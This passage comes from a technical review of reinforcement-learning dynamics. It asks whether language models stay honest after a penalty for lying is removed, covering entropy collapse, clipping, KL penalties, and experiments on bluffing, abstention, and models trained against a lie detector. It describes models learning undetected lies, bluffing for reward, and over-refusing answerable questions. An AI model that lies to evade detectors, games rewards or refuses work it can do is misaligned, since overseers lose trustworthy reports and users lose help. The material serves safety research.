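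With two options, a fixed baseline strictly between the two rewards can remove the risk, because every natural policy gradient update then favors the better option, even when the agent samples the worse one. For the coding agent, a baseline between 0.4 and 1 would make honest reports less likely each time the agent sampled one, so lying would become more likely even if the agent had not yet lied.

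Finding the best option is harder when there are three. Chung and colleagues ran 15 simulations with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, in which the policy initially chose the best option 0.6% of the time. With the baseline that minimizes the noise in the updates, some runs settled on the option worth 0.7. All runs moved toward the best option when the baseline was 0.5 higher, or when it was the policy's average reward. So less noise doesn't guarantee that a policy will stop favoring a worse option.

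GRPO falls between the two kinds of behavior. A group of all-honest responses doesn't push the policy toward honesty or lying, so GRPO can leave the policy where it is for a very long time but doesn't lock it in further.

The answer is less clear for PPO. Mei and colleagues note that researchers often interpret it as a form of natural policy gradient. If its learned prediction of the reward is slightly too low, its updates become committal, so an error that looks unimportant in training could affect how long the honesty lasts.

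### A case of real hysteresis

Hysteresis requires feedback that keeps a policy in place once it is there. Hwang and Hwang study test-time reinforcement learning, which has such feedback. The model samples several answers to a question and earns a reward for those that match the majority. An answer earns more reward because the model already prefers it, so training tends to collapse onto a single answer, right or wrong. To counter this, they add a term that spreads the policy over many answers and ask how strong it must be.

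In their mathematical model, only collapsed policies are stable when the spreading term is weak, and only spread-out policies are stable when it is strong. At intermediate strengths, both kinds are stable and the outcome depends on where training starts. When the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and the spreading term pulls toward equal probabilities for n answers, this intermediate range runs from 1/n to n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, that is from 0.10 to about 0.28. With two answers, both limits are 0.5 and the range disappears, so even a reward with this feedback produces no hysteresis in that version of the model.

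The first test of the theory used a small neural network that chose among 256 ordered actions in each of 32 situations. For a version of the spreading term that moved probability to neighboring actions, the theory predicted a window of strengths from 0.143 to 0.283. At strengths from 0.20 to 0.26, networks that started spread out stayed that way, and most situations that started collapsed stayed collapsed. Every network ended up collapsed at 0.14 and spread out at 0.28.

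The window appeared with both plain gradient steps and AdamW, but it was narrower with AdamW, which made the spread-out state less stable. Near that state, plain steps shrink along with the noisy gradients, while AdamW's steps stay about as large as its learning rate, so noise could carry the network out. Spread-out networks needed a strength of 0.16 to avoid collapse with plain steps and 0.20 with AdamW.

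Hwang and Hwang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They changed the strength of the spreading term slowly over 900 steps and used AdamW throughout. As the strength rose, the collapsed model spread out again at 0.243 in three runs and 0.240 in a fourth, against a predicted 0.243. As the strength fell, the spread-out model collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119. The model showed hysteresis because it collapsed at a lower strength than the one at which it spread out. But the questions shared weights and mostly collapsed onto the same letter, so each run amounts to about one independent observation. At fixed strengths, the outcome also depended on the random seed and the learning rate.

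Standardizing the rewards could remove the hysteresis. When Hwang and Hwang divided only the reward signal by its standard deviation, the small network ended in nearly the same state from both starting points at every strength they tried. When they also divided the spreading term, the hysteresis returned. In the language model, with a majority reward and only the reward signal divided, the gap between the two transitions vanished in one run but was wide in another.

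In the last setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model wrote out full solutions, and the spreading term was a bonus for rare answers. Without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the counted problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 kept this share below 2% when added before the division, but made little difference when added afterwards. The bonus also lowered the chance that a single sampled solution was correct, from 48% to 37%.

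These experiments vary the strength of exploration, whereas removing a penalty for lying changes the payoff gap. The coding agent's rewards are fixed, so its honest reports don't earn more reward as they become more common. Other training setups may reward a behavior more as it becomes more common. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, practice at honest attempts increases the reward for honesty. Repeatedly retraining a lie detector on the model's latest answers might also increase the reward for an established habit, though Hwang and Hwang didn't test this.

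One of their results suggests even an extreme collapse can end quickly. They started some runs from a language model so collapsed that, on the median question, all the other letters together had a probability of about 2 in 100 million. They then trained it with the bonus for rare answers. In all eight runs where the bonus was above the predicted threshold, most questions left the collapsed state within 20 to 240 steps.

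A typical question would have yielded fewer than 8,000 samples in that time, almost certainly all with the same letter. Hwang and Hwang conclude that such questions changed only because they shared weights with others. The return-time formula treats each prompt separately, so it can greatly overestimate the delay if training still samples the missing behavior on a few related prompts. But the bonus favored any rare letter and the questions were very similar, so lying might spread more slowly from one kind of task to another.

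## Do language models in training stop sampling lies?

Entropy is much easier to track during training than the lie rate, because measuring it doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are lies. Researchers have found that entropy often falls steeply, but they have much less evidence about lying. The fall in entropy is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that exploration collapse could explain the coding agent's honesty.

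### How fast entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems. The training algorithms included GRPO and several related methods, by default without a KL penalty. They measured the average entropy per token (a word or fragment of a word) in the models' answers to training problems.

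Entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and then kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. If the coding agent's training followed this pattern, most of the variety in its outputs could be gone before the developers stopped rerunning the tests.

Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between entropy and performance with the formula

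R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on problems held out from training, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. As H approaches zero, e^H approaches 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. For the Qwen2.5 family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The authors add that the pattern may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from outside the policy found different ones.

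They explain the fall by looking at which answers training reinforces. For plain policy-gradient training, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

−η · Cov(log π(x), π(x)·A(x)),

where η is the learning rate, π(x) is the probability of answer x and A(x) is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the answers that the model already favors tend to earn above-average rewards. Training then makes likely answers even likelier, and entropy falls. A rare answer with a high advantage has the opposite effect. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was a better guide to being right.

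In the two-answer model of the coding agent, this covariance is proportional to zΔq²(1 − q)². While the penalty is in force and lies are rare, z and Δ are both negative, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Once lying earns more reward than honesty, Δ is positive, and entropy should rise as lies return. But at a lie rate of 0.0001, q² is one in 100 million, so the rise would be far too small to notice at first.

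*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, describes the decline in exploration as a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful answers narrows the policy, a narrower policy finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even smaller set of answers. This describes training under constant rewards well. After the rewards change, the process can start to reverse if the model samples even one rare success.

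### Which updates lower the entropy

Later work suggests that models can improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO. In one run, a bonus kept entropy close to its initial level, and accuracy on a math competition still rose, ending higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on a test of instruction following. The formula from Cui and colleagues therefore seems to describe runs in which nobody controls entropy, rather than a general limit on what a model can learn.

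Jin and colleagues also traced most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. The model samples likely tokens most often, so they receive most of these increases. Negative advantages usually spread probability out again, because they mostly lower the probabilities of likely tokens.

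The researchers tested this by training only on tokens whose advantages were zero or had one sign. They also varied GRPO's clipping rule, which applies when training makes several updates from one batch. By default, a sampled token stops contributing to the updates once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative.

| Training setup | Final entropy |
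|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 |
| Only tokens with positive or zero advantages | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with negative or zero advantages | 0.88 |
| Limit on increases loosened to 28% | 0.54 |
| Limit on decreases loosened to 28% | 0.016 |
| Limit on decreases tightened to 12% | 0.047 |

A negative advantage spreads probability out when the punished token was likely, but concentrates the policy further when the token was already rare, as the first token of a lie might be. The third row therefore doesn't show that a penalty for lying preserves exploration. The last two rows fit this account, since entropy ended slightly lower when the probabilities of rare tokens with negative advantages could fall further in each batch, and higher when they could fall less.

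The limit on increases could also slow the return of lying. If the token that begins a lie had a probability of 0.0001 when the model sampled it, that sample stops raising the probability once it reaches 0.00012. The probability then doesn't increase again until another batch contains such a lie. *Learning on the Job* (2025) found a similarly large effect of this limit on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems. Entropy fell steadily when increases and decreases were both limited to 20%. With a looser limit on increases, entropy rose and test accuracy was much better.

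Clipping can change entropy even when the rewards carry no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates this effect by analyzing random rewards, and reports that the limit on decreases in a token's probability raises entropy while the limit on increases lowers it. Two developers who use the same penalty for lying could therefore end up with very different amounts of exploration if their clipping settings differ.

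Jin and colleagues also found that reusing each batch for more updates sharply lowered final entropy, from 0.118 with one update per batch to 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Less varied training data tended to lower it too, which could matter if a penalty phase consisted mostly of one kind of report.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. In their account, entropy falls because tokens whose updates lower it consistently outweigh those whose updates raise it. The imbalance may come from very few tokens. In the first training step of one model, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 5.65 among the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 overall. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports a similar concentration over 50 steps with a different model. A large fall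 in average entropy is therefore weak evidence about what happened to any particular choice, such as whether to lie.

### Why low entropy doesn't rule out lying

Suppose the coding agent's report is 200 tokens long and a single token decides whether the report is a lie. If the agent lies half the time, that choice adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the report's total entropy, which is about 0.0035 per token. If the agent lies once in 10,000 reports, the choice adds about 0.000005 per token. The average entropy would therefore hardly change if the agent went from lying half the time to almost never lying, and a small change in how it words its reports could hide the difference.

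So an agent can have high entropy without ever lying, and it can still lie often when its entropy is low. The standard GRPO run above had an average entropy of 0.018 per token, which adds up to about 3.6 over 200 tokens. A choice among 36 equally likely reports has about the same entropy, and half of those reports could be lies. The average also covers many prompts, so an agent could be almost deterministic on most of them and still lie on the few where the temptation is strongest.

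In principle, a low enough entropy does constrain the lie rate on a given prompt. If the total entropy of the report is below about 0.001, the agent must either lie less than once in 10,000 times or tell the truth that rarely. Entropy alone can't show which, since an agent that always tells the same lie has an entropy of zero.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes a related criticism, that average token entropy combines uncertainty about whether an answer will succeed with variety in how the model solves the problem. Separating the two showed that failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones. The variety of correct solutions shrank in every trained model for which the study could report it. The study used two sizes of one model family and one random seed. A similar analysis of the coding agent would first sort the reports into honest and deceptive ones.

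Measuring distance from the reference model doesn't replace such an analysis either. *ReCo* (2026) compared standard GRPO with a modified version on a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. The final entropy was 0.041 with standard GRPO and 0.164 with the modified version, but the KL divergences from the reference model were on a similar scale.

### A model that stopped answering

In experiments by Cui and colleagues, a KL penalty kept entropy stable, but the models performed worse. Stable average entropy doesn't guarantee that a model will keep taking a particular action. Che and colleagues directly observed the loss of one action in the models that stopped answering questions.

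They restricted the first token of each response to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused. This let them read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. Wrong answers lost points, and the training set mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy.

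The best policy would answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Che and colleagues prove that plain policy-gradient training approaches this policy if the KL penalty is weak enough and each question has its own log-odds of answering. In their model of the collapse, the questions share parameters. The log-odds of answering a question are a confidence signal, which varies between questions within a fixed range, plus an offset shared by all questions. Losses on hard questions push the offset down, which also lowers the probability of answering easy ones.

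As the model answers less, it makes fewer penalized mistakes, and its average reward rises toward zero. Under the paper's conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. In the two-answer model, the lie rate under a penalty declines in the same way. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would see steady improvement while the model stopped answering questions it could answer correctly.

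Dividing rewards by their standard deviation speeds up the decline to about 1/t², until each group averages fewer than one answer. Che and colleagues tested the theory by attaching a four-parameter decision rule to a frozen language model. In theory, the average update should scale as the answer probability to the power 0.5 with this division and 1 without it. The measured powers were 0.507 and 0.951, respectively.

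The KL penalty's effect fades as an action becomes rare, and the total penalty for abandoning the action is also limited. In the paper's simulations, the reference model answers 88% of questions, so refusing everything has a KL divergence of about ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. With a penalty strength of 0.05, this subtracts only 0.1 points per question, which can be less than the model gains by avoiding wrong answers. The penalty would be even smaller for the coding agent. If the reference model lied 10% of the time, never lying would subtract 0.05 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.005 points per report.

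In theory, the KL penalty keeps the answer rate above zero, but Che and colleagues put the minimum at only about 10^(−13) for a penalty strength of 0.01, and training would take an extremely long time to reach it. If the two distributions in the KL term were swapped, the minimum would be much higher, roughly proportional to the penalty's strength.

In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability that it would answer a question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, across 500 held-out questions that it could usually get right. By step 8,000, the median was no more than 0.00002. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

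To identify the cause, they repeated the runs with the same KL penalty and random choices but without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones in the original runs.

This result complicates testing the coding agent's honesty by checking whether its lie rate stays low on kinds of prompt the penalty never covered. An honest disposition should keep the rate low there, but shared parameters could do the same. If the penalty lowers a general tendency to report success, the agent may also stop lying about tasks where lying was never penalized. Che and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so it remains unclear how far such an effect would reach.

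In the single run where a 7-billion-parameter model eventually resumed answering, the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. By step 10 its answer rate had collapsed, and it stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Then, with the rewards unchanged, the median answer rate returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, although the mean reached only 0.65. A developer who stopped at step 6,000 would have seen thousands of steps of stable refusal shortly before the model began answering again.

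Both models came from the same family, and the researchers built the training mixture to satisfy the conditions for collapse. They didn't test refusals in the model's own words. A coding agent can lie in many ways and at many points in a report, so its lies could be harder to eliminate than a choice that depends on one token.

### Replacing the choice with a confidence score

Che and colleagues' solution is to require an answer to every question, along with a number from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence that the answer is right. Developers decide afterward which answers to withhold. For an answer with confidence c, the score is

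α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The squared term rewards accurate confidence. Because the model always produces a number, training can always adjust it, and the reward signal doesn't disappear as it does when the model stops answering.

Without the correctness term, a model could raise its score by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence. That strategy scores 1, while a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 averages 0.79. With the term included at α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the averages are 1 and 1.39, so trying to be right scores higher.

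In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, coverage (the share of questions the model would answer after thresholding) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter run ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence scores came from a small linear layer that read the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

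The same approach would probably make the coding agent's honesty end sooner. Suppose such a layer estimated the probability that the tests pass, and the developers scored its estimates against the reruns. If they then stopped the reruns and began to reward high estimates, training could raise the estimates immediately, even if the agent had never sampled a lie. A lack of sampled lies would therefore no longer keep the agent honest.

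### Training against a lie detector

To study lying itself, Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts those facts. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on a language model's internal activations. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a caught lie scored −1. Simulated labelers chose between answers with probabilities set by these scores, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and rarely preferred a caught lie.

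The researchers compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the fixed pairs of answers without sampling new ones. GRPO sampled new answers from the model and scored them with a reward model trained on the same labels.

Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the lie detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With a detector that caught 95%, a GRPO model lied in 8% of its answers. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and their lie rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

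Cundy and Gleave attribute much of this difference to exploration. GRPO scores several of the model's own answers to each question, so it can find the lies with the highest reward, whereas DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers. This suggests that a model that explores little can stay honest even when some lies would get a higher reward than the truth.

However, most of the ordinary lies in DPO's data earned less reward than honesty. If the detector catches a share d of them, their average reward is 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, which exceeds the reward for honesty only when d is less than one-third. At a detection rate of 80%, their average reward is −0.4.

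The DPO models also lied about as often as their labels favored lying. Cundy and Gleave estimate that a model that simply matched the labelers' preferences would lie 5% of the time with a perfect detector and 73% of the time with a useless one, with the rate falling linearly as detection improves. At a detection rate of 82%, such a model would lie 17% of the time. A DPO model trained with such a detector lied in 15% of its answers, so its honesty largely reflects what its data favored.

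This wasn't exploration collapse either, because every DPO training pair contained a lie. DPO only prevented the model from trying new lies. DPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, including its loss function and its lack of a separate reward model, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in honesty comes from exploration alone.

The honest GRPO models aren't a clear case of exploration collapse either. If a model lied in 8% of its answers to every question, nearly half of its groups of eight would contain both a lie and an honest answer. Cundy and Gleave suggest that, with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the reward model had failed to learn that the few undetected lies received higher rewards. When they gave the reward model access to the true rewards, GRPO generally produced more lying at the same detection rate. These models may have stayed honest because the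 rewards used in training were still higher for honest answers.

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the lie rate fell toward zero as the KL penalty grew stronger. At strengths below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting the answers also became nearly uniform in wording. The KL penalty had much less effect with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and no significant effect on DPO.

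The KL penalty could prevent lying here, even though it failed to preserve answering in Che and colleagues' experiment, because it is much larger for taking up a rare behavior than for giving one up. If the reference model lies 1% of the time, a policy that always lies has a KL divergence from it of ln(100), or about 4.6, while a policy that never lies has a divergence of about 0.01. A KL penalty toward a mostly honest reference model can therefore discourage lying, but it does very little to keep occasional lies in the samples.

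Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, and their models had already been trained for honesty before the experiment. They measured lying with another language model, whose judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a lying rate of 15% from one of 85%, but not one lie in 1,000 answers from one in a million.

Researchers could test the effect of removing a penalty by relabeling the data partway through training so that caught lies received the same reward as undetected ones. Every pair used in DPO would then provide evidence that lying is rewarded, even if the model itself never lied. Under GRPO, the model would still have to sample a lie before the lie's reward could affect training.

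## What happened when the reward for honesty was cut in the middle of training?

Bottman and Oblomkov cut the reward for honesty partway through training and counted how often the model then sampled a dishonest answer. We can use that count to check whether the model stayed honest because it sampled too few lies for training to reward.

### The logic task

In each problem, the model is given some facts and if-then rules about 20 statements and must decide whether a goal statement follows from them. It answers "derivable" or "underivable" and adds a certificate that a program can check. For "derivable", the certificate is a proof. For "underivable", it is a complete list of the statements that do follow, which must not include the goal.

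When the goal doesn't follow, no valid proof exists, so answering "derivable" is a bluff and always earns b. The honest answer earns r if the checker accepts the certificate, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The bluff earns partial credit because the checker can't distinguish it from a true claim with an invalid proof.

The main model had 3 billion parameters, and b was 0.6. After fine-tuning on solved examples, the model gave the honest verdict on 99% of underivable problems, but only 77% of its certificates for them were valid. These figures count an honest verdict with a faulty certificate as honest, although it earns no reward. The evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so they can miss bluffs that would appear in training samples.

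### The threshold, and how a penalty moves it

On underivable problems, the payoff gap is

Δ = b − pr,

so honesty earns more than bluffing when pr/b is greater than 1. Bottman and Oblomkov set this ratio by choosing r. At a ratio of 3.0, r is 2.33, an honest attempt earns 1.8 on average and Δ is −1.2. At a ratio of 0.95, r is 0.737, an honest attempt earns 0.57 and Δ is +0.03.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven combinations of task and starting model. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, although some on a code task were still recovering when training stopped. A few runs with ratios slightly below 1 stayed honest. They calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would move the threshold for this model to about r = b, or a ratio of 0.77, but they haven't tested this.

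A penalty of size f for bluffing changes the ratio to pr/(b − f). Suppose r is 0.737 and the developers deduct 0.41 points for each bluff. A bluff then earns 0.19 points, and the ratio is 3.0. If they drop the penalty, the ratio falls to 0.95, the same fall as cutting r from 2.33 to 0.737 with no penalty. If f is larger than b, bluffing loses points, and honesty is better at any success rate.

The two changes aren't fully equivalent. With the penalty, Δ in the first phase would be −0.38 instead of −1.2, so the updates toward honesty would be smaller. Penalizing only bluffs also requires knowing the true answer, which the coding agent's developers got from their reruns but the certificate checker alone can't provide.

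### The cut

After 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, the model was 99.5% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov then cut r to 0.737 and trained it for another 100 steps. Because the first phase had raised the success rate to 0.866, an honest attempt still earned 0.64 on average, compared with 0.6 for a bluff.

The table gives the percentage of honest verdicts at the lower reward. The second row shows a control run whose first phase rewarded honest attempts at random, and the last row gives the range over four runs trained at the lower reward from the start.

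| First phase | Success rate at step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 3.0, certificates checked | 0.87 | 97 | 89 | 94 | 98 | 99 |
| Ratio 3.0, paid at random | 0.76 | 97 | 83 | 67 | 29 | 83 |
| None | 0.77 | 88–90 | 47–61 | 30–48 | 6–72 | 38–82 |

The later rows count against exploration collapse, though the first row alone might suggest it. In the first ten steps after the cut, the model gave about 2,500 answers to underivable problems, none of them bluffs. Bluffs then made up 0.8% of its answers in steps 11 to 20 and about 8% in steps 21 to 60, before falling to 1.8% in the last 20 steps.

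Between steps 21 and 100, 99 groups contained both a bluff and an honest attempt, so training did compare the two. Honesty earned more reward in 81% to 94% of these groups, depending on the stretch of training. Honest attempts were valid 87% to 92% of the time, above the 81% they needed to earn more than bluffing. Honesty persisted in this run because it earned more reward.

The counts also suggest that the model briefly bluffed every time on some problems. About 1,100 of its answers in those 80 steps were bluffs, but the 99 mixed groups of eight can account for at most 693. The other 400 or so must have come from groups where all eight answers were bluffs, so the model probably stopped bluffing on those problems because of what it learned on others.

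### The control that paid at random

In the control's first phase, each honest verdict earned r with a fixed probability of 0.773, the model's original success rate, whether or not its certificate was valid. The average reward at the start was therefore the same as with the checker, but the model had no incentive to write better certificates.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a reward shouldn't improve the model. In its mathematical model of training with an unreliable checker, the direction of training depends on how much more often the checker rewards valid answers than invalid ones. If it rewards both at the same rate, accuracy drifts without systematic improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model, which learned math almost as well as usual when researchers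 flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions but learned nothing when they flipped half. Random rewards have improved some models in other studies, but here the success rate stayed flat at 0.76.

The randomly rewarded model was 98% to 100% honest throughout its first phase, about as honest as the model trained with the checker. Both then trained at the lower reward for honesty with the checker on. For the randomly rewarded model, a bluff now received about 0.04 more reward than an honest attempt. Bluffs rose to 25% of its training answers on underivable problems in steps 41 to 60 and 57% in steps 61 to 80. By step 100, its success rate had reached 0.85, high enough for honesty to receive more reward than bluffing again, and it was 83% honest.

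The difference in success rates correctly predicts which model would relapse, while honesty at the moment of the cut does not, but there was only one run of each kind. Greedy evaluations could also have hidden a difference in how often the two models would sample a bluff.

### Runs in which bluffing clearly earned more

Another of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs more closely resembles the removal of a penalty. They first trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with a reward only for valid certificates. Then they introduced a reward of 0.6 for a bluff and lowered r from 1 to 0.419. The model's success rate was 0.86 by then, but the ratio was only 0.60, so a bluff earned 0.24 more on average than an honest attempt.

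The model was 97% honest after 20 steps, 34% after 40 and 0% after 60. A model trained at the same ratio from the start was 59% honest after 20 steps and 0% after 40. The earlier training therefore delayed the collapse by about 20 steps. This is only one run, but it shows that near-perfect honesty can disappear quickly when bluffing earns more reward.

The delay was also far shorter than the return-time formula predicts. With a gap of about −0.8 for 100 steps and then +0.24, the formula gives more than 300 steps before bluffing returns to its original rate. For the randomly rewarded model, it gives about 3,000. Both models were already less honest after 20 steps than before any reinforcement learning.

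Several assumptions of the formula fail here. It treats all problems as identical, but the model's certificates failed more often on some problems than on others, so bluffing gained more on those problems. The runs also used Adam, which can shorten the delay. Early training on derivable problems pushes the model toward bluffing, so the first phase may have strengthened honesty less than its payoff gap implies.

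### The harder task

Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the experiment on problems whose proofs are three levels deep instead of two. A second 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for this task, began with a success rate of 0.66. Training it for 200 steps with no reward for bluffs raised this to 0.77. They then set r to 1.39 times b, which gave a ratio of 0.92 for the model before the 200 steps and 1.07 after them.

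Three runs that started from the improved model stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs that started from the original model fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%. The two models were almost equally honest before this training, at 94.2% and 96.5%, so their initial honesty can't explain much of the difference.

The improved model, however, stayed mostly honest only when honesty earned more on average than bluffing. When they trained it at a ratio of 0.93 instead of 1.07, its honesty fell to 19% within 40 steps and was 38% when training stopped at step 100, although it had the same training history in both cases.

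This is path dependence, since the original and improved models behaved differently under the same rewards. But the first phase mattered because it made the model better at the honest task. The three original-model runs were also still changing when training ended, so some of the difference might have disappeared with more training.

### Why falling honesty sometimes recovers

When the ratio starts below 1, training makes honest attempts rarer, but the remaining attempts still give the model practice, which raises p. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. If p passes b/r while honest attempts are common, honesty becomes the better choice and recovers, but if the attempts run out first, honesty collapses.

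They tested the idea with eleven matched pairs of runs, in which one run used the checker and the other gave rewards at random. In the nine pairs where the ratio began below 1, five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again, two had no clear outcome and two collapsed. All nine randomly rewarded runs collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, the four checked runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest by step 160, while their randomly rewarded counterparts ended at 0% or 1%.

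The success rate rose mostly because the models improved, though a model could also appear to improve by attempting only the problems it already solves. In the four checked runs at 0.95, certificates at the end of training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Comparing results on the same problems, Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of those points to better certificates and 1 to easier problems.

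They also built a simulation of the race, which assumes that practice raises the success rate in proportion to the share of honest attempts, up to a limit. They fitted it to other runs and used it to predict the outcomes near the threshold. In two versions, a checked run had no chance of recovering at a ratio of 0.80, a 15% to 59% chance at 0.93, and a near certainty of recovering at 0.95. In the actual runs, none of the three recovered at 0.80, one of two did at 0.93, and all four did at 0.95. For the harder task at 0.92, they recorded a predicted 4% to 13% chance of recovery per run before the runs finished, and none of the three recovered within 160 steps.

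At ratios of 0.80 and below, the honest attempts disappeared. In the runs on the easier task that started from the original model, honesty was at most 2% by step 40 and zero by step 60. This is exploration collapse in the opposite direction, since the honest action was the one that was lost. The collapse looks permanent, but the longest of these runs had only 100 steps.

In one of the code runs, honesty recovered after falling to zero in evaluations. The model had to judge whether a program was correct or buggy, and answering "correct" earned b without a check. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of held-out buggy programs that a 3-billion-parameter code model called buggy fell from 66% to zero at steps 30 and 40, then rose to 39% by step 100. The absence of honest verdicts on 337 programs in an evaluation therefore didn't mean that honesty had disappeared from training for good.

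Other researchers have seen similar collapses in tasks where the sure option is to give up. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to solve mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and retreating to an easily reached safe square earned a reward in between. When the safe square earned 0.4, GRPO and a similar method soon produced policies that always retreated. Arora and colleagues observed that useful learning was possible when the reward for the safe square was below the policy's success rate, which is the condition pr/b > 1 with r = 1.

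Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a deduction for wrong answers and the option to say "I don't know". With a 10-point deduction, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles near step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a 20-point deduction, it ended up declining every puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise in declined puzzles as the model learning when to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest the race as the mechanism. This fits the rewards, because answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is right more than 91% of the time with the 10-point deduction, or 95% with the 20-point deduction.

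Their own runs on grade-school math are consistent with this account. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was initially right on 70% of the problems it answered. When the deduction for wrong answers was set so that answering beat abstaining only above 75% accuracy, the model passed that level within 40 steps and kept answering 94% of the problems. When the threshold was 90%, the model reached 77% in one run and 80% in another. In both runs it ended up abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. No run in this setting gave rewards at random, so the explanation is less certain here than for the logic task.

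### The early dip and the return of bluffs

Even at a ratio above 1, honesty can dip at first because of carry-over from the derivable problems. Bottman and Oblomkov show that honesty rises at a given step only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s(W_o·c)/(W_t·b).

Each problem gets the weight h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers "underivable". The weight is largest when the model gives both verdicts equally often. W_t is the total weight of the underivable problems, W_o is the total weight of the derivable ones, and p̃ is the success rate averaged with these weights. c is the reward advantage of the right verdict on derivable problems, and s measures how strongly updates on those problems carry over to the underivable ones.

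For the 3-billion-parameter model on the easier task, W_o/W_t started at 1.57, s was 1.03 and c was about 1. These values give κ = 2.7, so honesty would have risen immediately only if p̃r/b had been at least 3.7. In five runs with p̃r/b between 1.07 and 1.6, the model learned the derivable problems within 11 to 18 steps, and 1 + κ fell to the level of p̃r/b. Honesty began to recover later, at steps 29 to 34, partly because Adam keeps moving the weights in the direction of past gradients.

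When the first phase uses a generous ratio, this process finishes before the cut, which helps explain why the model trained with the checker avoided a large dip. It can't be the whole explanation, because the randomly rewarded model also had 100 steps at the generous ratio and still fell to 29%.

The formula may also explain why bluffs returned after ten steps without any. When nearly every underivable problem gets an honest verdict, W_t becomes very small, and κ can rise again even if only a few derivable problems remain unsettled. Those problems could then push the model toward answering "derivable" on every problem.

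Too much reward for honest verdicts can make a model call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 3.0, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct by step 100, down from 80% and 74%. Their high scores on buggy programs therefore reflected a bias toward saying "buggy" as well as honesty. The same ratio caused little harm on the easier logic task, where the model still answered 98% of derivable problems correctly.

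### What the collapsed models still represent

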